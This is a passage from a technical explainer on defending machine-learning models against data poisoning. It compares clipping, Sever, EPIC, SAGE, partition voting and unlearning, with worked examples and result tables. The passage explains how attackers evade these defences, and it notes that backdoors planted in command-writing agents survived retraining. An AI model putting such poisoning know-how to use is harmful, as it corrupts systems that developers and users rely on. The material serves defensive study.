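If one poisoned point at x = 1 and y = −21 is added to the ten points at x = 1 and y = 1, ordinary training settles at θ = −1. Clipping with C = 1 and no noise limits the poisoned point's gradient to at most 1, so training settles at 0.9. But five such points move θ to 0.5, because clipping limits each point separately and their effects add up. The noise is meant to mask this combined effect, but it also masks some of what the model would learn from the clean examples.

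*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested gradient shaping as a general defence. It found that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients tend to point in different directions. In one attack on a model already trained on clean data, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one. Differentially private training reduced that ratio to 1.1.

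The table shows their results for feature-collision attacks on a logistic regression model of customer purchases, trained on 10,000 records. The last column gives the share of its accuracy that the model lost because of the defence.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One poison | None | 46.6% | – |
| One poison | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| Several poisons | Clipping | At least 94.7% | About 1% |
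| Several poisons | Clipping and noise | 7.1% | 75% |

Clipping raised the average number of poisons the attacker needed from 1.1 to 5.4. But an attacker who knows about clipping can add more poison, and adding enough noise to stop that attacker ruined the model.

For indiscriminate attacks, the benefit of clipping depended on the poison. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell coats from dresses and added poison equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poison was random label flips, clipping cut the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack that used thousands of copies of just three images, clipping made no difference or, at the tightest setting they reported, raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

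Private training can also help people who later fine-tune a model. When Hong and colleagues trained the purchase model privately on clean data and then retrained it normally on poisoned data, a single poison succeeded 16.7% of the time instead of 46.6%. Attackers with several poisons still always succeeded, but they needed about twice as many.

Gradient matching is harder to stop with differentially private training, because the attack spreads its effect over hundreds of images. Geiping and colleagues tested this defence against 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% required so much noise that accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 20 percentage points. They still called strong differential privacy the only existing defence that could partly mitigate the attack. These results date from 2020, and any improvement in the accuracy of private training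 since then could reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Sever: finding the direction that poisons share

Long gradients are an unreliable sign of poison, because an attacker can use many examples with gradients of ordinary length that all point the same way. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for this agreement instead. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data.
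2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which these gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the gradients.
4. Give each example the score ((gᵢ − average) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

Suppose a model has 500 parameters, and the gradients of 10,000 clean examples vary randomly by about 1 in each parameter, so a clean gradient has a length of about 22. An attacker adds 500 poisoned examples whose gradients all have a length of 10 and point in the same direction. Because training has stopped, the average gradient over all examples is zero, so the clean gradients must average −0.5 in that direction.

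The poisoned gradients are less than half as long as the clean ones, so a filter that removes the longest gradients would remove clean examples first. But the variance is about 6 along the poison's direction and about 1 along any other. Sever therefore scores examples along the poison's direction, where a poisoned example scores 100 and clean examples average 1.25.

The algorithm also has a guarantee, which applies to a version that chooses the cut-off for removal at random. Let ε here be the poisoned share of the data and σ the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction. With probability at least 90%, the final model's average gradient on the true, unpoisoned distribution is no longer than

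γ + constant × σ × √ε

where γ measures how close training comes to a zero gradient. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate a poisoned share of only about one over the square root of that number, or 0.1% for a model with a million parameters.

A small gradient means that the model is nearly as good as one trained without poison if the loss is convex, but not if the model is a neural network. A model with a small average gradient can also still misclassify one chosen photograph, so the guarantee offers little protection against targeted attacks.

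Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear models. On a dataset of 4,137 Enron emails with 1% poison, the most damaging attack they tried raised the error from 3% to 7.3% with Sever. The same amount of poison raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5% with other defences. With 3% poison, the error with Sever reached 13.5% because the model classified some poisons correctly at first, so their gradients were zero until Sever had removed the others. A third round of removal brought the error in the worst cases down to 7.4% or less.

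The researchers who tested Sever varied the attacks' settings and reported those that hurt it most. This partly tests Sever against an informed attacker, but they did not design a new attack around its scoring rule. The defender also had an advantage, because the number of examples removed in each round depended on the true amount of poison.

Lu and colleagues later tested Sever against gradient canceling on handwritten digits, allowing Sever to remove as many examples as the attacker had added. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. "Clipped poison" means the attacker kept every pixel value within the range of the clean images.

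| Model | Poison ratio | Unclipped poison | After Sever | Clipped poison | After Sever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.0 | 65.0 | 29.0 | 27.9 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

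At a 3% poisoning ratio, Sever recovered 10 of the 22.8 points that logistic regression had lost, but only 1.6 of 11.3 when the attacker clipped the poison. A real attacker usually has to clip regardless of the defence, because the images must be valid. Sever also recovered less at higher ratios, probably because each poisoned example then needs a smaller gradient to cancel that of the clean data, and so stands out less.

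Even so, Sever did better than the alternatives in the same tests. A defence that removes the examples with the largest estimated influence on the model never recovered more than one point.

### EPIC: removing examples that stand alone

Targeted poison can be harder to find. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned images were distributed like those of clean images, so filters based on features did little better than random guessing.

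EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman published in 2022, looks for poisoned examples by comparing gradients. During training, it repeatedly picks a set of representative examples, groups the others around them by the similarity of their gradients, and drops examples that remain isolated. The defender does not need to know in advance which examples are poisoned.

EPIC stops attacks but discards a lot of clean data. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested it on a classifier trained on top of a frozen network with only 50 images from each of ten classes. The feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks all failed completely, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at EPIC's milder settings, and to 33% or less at its strictest. They explain that EPIC's inventors had reported better results after fine-tuning on the full CIFAR-10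 training set.

De Gaspari and colleagues proposed a different filter for the same setting. It measures the average and variance of an image's signals at several layers of the frozen network and removes the image if these resemble another class more than its own. On average across four network designs, 4% of the gradient-matching attacks that had worked without a defence still succeeded with the filter, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The attacker in these tests knew the frozen network and the training data but did not adapt the poison to the filter.

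### SAGE: comparing images with confirmed poison

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, assumes that an expert has already confirmed a few images in the dataset as clean or poisoned, and it does not inspect gradients. By default, the confirmed images are two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in total.

A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts every image into a list of features. SAGE then compares each unverified image with the 22 verified ones and calculates

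poison score = (sum of exp(τ × s) over verified poisons) / (sum of exp(τ × s) over all verified images)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two images' features, and the scale τ (unrelated to the poisoning threshold) determines how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. For example, with τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images would score 0.57, so SAGE would remove it. SAGE fits no parameters to the 22 images, which are too few to train a classifier on.

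Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other defences against 500 gradient-matching poisons in CIFAR-10. The next table gives the average results over 20 poisoned datasets with a perturbation bound of 16. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Images removed | Poisons removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
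| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |

SAGE was far better at finding the poison, but the success and accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10%. Geiping and colleagues had found that their attack on ImageNet still worked when the victim trained on only half the data and half the poison. Removing 225 of 50,000 images should also lower accuracy by much less than five points. Some other difference between the defended and undefended training runs may account for part of both drops, so the number of poisons SAGE found is better evidence that it works than the attack's failure is.

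SAGE worked less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found about half of 250 poisons and reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

SAGE also depends on someone finding the first two poisons, which human inspectors usually miss. When the verified clean images did not cover the classes evenly, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of around 200.

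Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who knew about it. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two confirmed poisons would reveal little about the rest. This might make each poison less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Spoiling the attacker's calculation

A defender can try to disrupt the attacker's calculated pixel changes by altering the images again before training. Random cropping and mirroring greatly weakened gradient matching, but the attack regained most of its lost success when Geiping and colleagues included the same operations in it. This is one of the few direct tests of a defence against an attacker who knew about it.

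Augmentation helped even less against gradient canceling. Lu and colleagues tried MaxUp, which makes several randomly altered copies of each training example and trains on the copy with the highest loss. On handwritten digits, MaxUp never recovered more than 0.2 points of accuracy. Gradient canceling can make large changes, so slight random alterations may leave much of its effect intact.

Adding random noise to training images follows the same idea. Noise larger than the attacker's changes can hide them, but it also hides fine detail in clean images. Even weak noise can reduce accuracy. The random noise that Fowl and colleagues compared with their poison lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points.

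A defender can also generate poison and train the model to resist it. At each step, the training program alters some images in the batch to cause the current model to make mistakes on others. It then trains the model on both the altered and the targeted images, all with correct labels, so the model learns to resist this kind of poison. De Gaspari and colleagues list this among the defences that prevent poisoning effectively but lower accuracy on new images.

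### Voting over separate partitions

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2021) confines each poisoned example to one model in an ensemble. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k partitions, based only on its content. The defender trains a separate model on each partition and classifies each new input by a vote among the models.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,200 models vote and the correct class wins by 700 votes to 300. Each poisoned example added can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 199 such changes, the correct class still wins by 501 to 499, so adding up to 199 examples cannot change this prediction. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new version may go to a different partition.

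As with parameter-space certificates, this guarantee covers every attack within the limit, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. It requires no analysis of gradients and makes no assumptions about what the poison looks like. However, it covers only predictions with a wide enough margin, and each model trains on little data. With the 60,000 MNIST digits split into 3,000 partitions, each model trains on about 20 images.

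Lu and colleagues tested the method against gradient canceling at a poison ratio of 0.8%. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits for a single model and for a vote among 1,200 models.

| Model type | Single, clean data | Single, poisoned data | Vote, clean data | Vote, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Three-layer network | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
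| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 93.9% |

Voting reduced the damage from poison for all three types of model. But for the two neural networks, dividing the data lowered accuracy more than the attack did on a single model, so a defender would have had higher accuracy by doing nothing. Using 3,000 partitions lowered clean accuracy further, to 93.2% for the convolutional network.

The method is therefore more useful to someone who needs a guarantee than to someone who wants the highest accuracy under this attack. But the guarantee covered only about half of the test images for logistic regression with 3,000 partitions. Sosnin and colleagues also note that training and running so many models takes a lot of computation. Each model can be small, but every prediction requires all of them.

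### Repairing a model after training

If a developer discovers poison after training, the most reliable repair is to remove it and retrain from scratch. This may cost too much for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples with less work.

Exact unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples, producing the same model as retraining without them. One method, SISA, divides the data into separate parts much as Deep Partition Aggregation does, trains a model on each, and retrains only the models whose data has changed. The developer has to divide the data before training, and this can lower accuracy, as it can in defences that use voting.

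Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to bring it close to the one that retraining would produce. One approach reverses the calculation behind implicit differentiation. With the ten clean points and the poisoned point at x = 1 and y = −1, training settles at θ = 0.818. After the developer deletes the poisoned point, the remaining ten have an average gradient of −0.182 at that θ. Their Hessian is 1, so one correction of +0.182 brings θ to exactly 1.

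The correction is exact here because the loss is a parabola. Sosnin and colleagues note that guarantees based on this kind of approximation can be inaccurate for neural networks, whose loss is not a parabola.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested approximate unlearning against indiscriminate and targeted poison in image classifiers and language models (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2024). Existing methods failed to remove the poison's effects, even with a fairly large computing budget.

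Unlearning also requires a list of the poisoned examples, which developers often don't have. Further training on clean data doesn't require this list, but it did not remove the backdoors that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted in command-writing agents.
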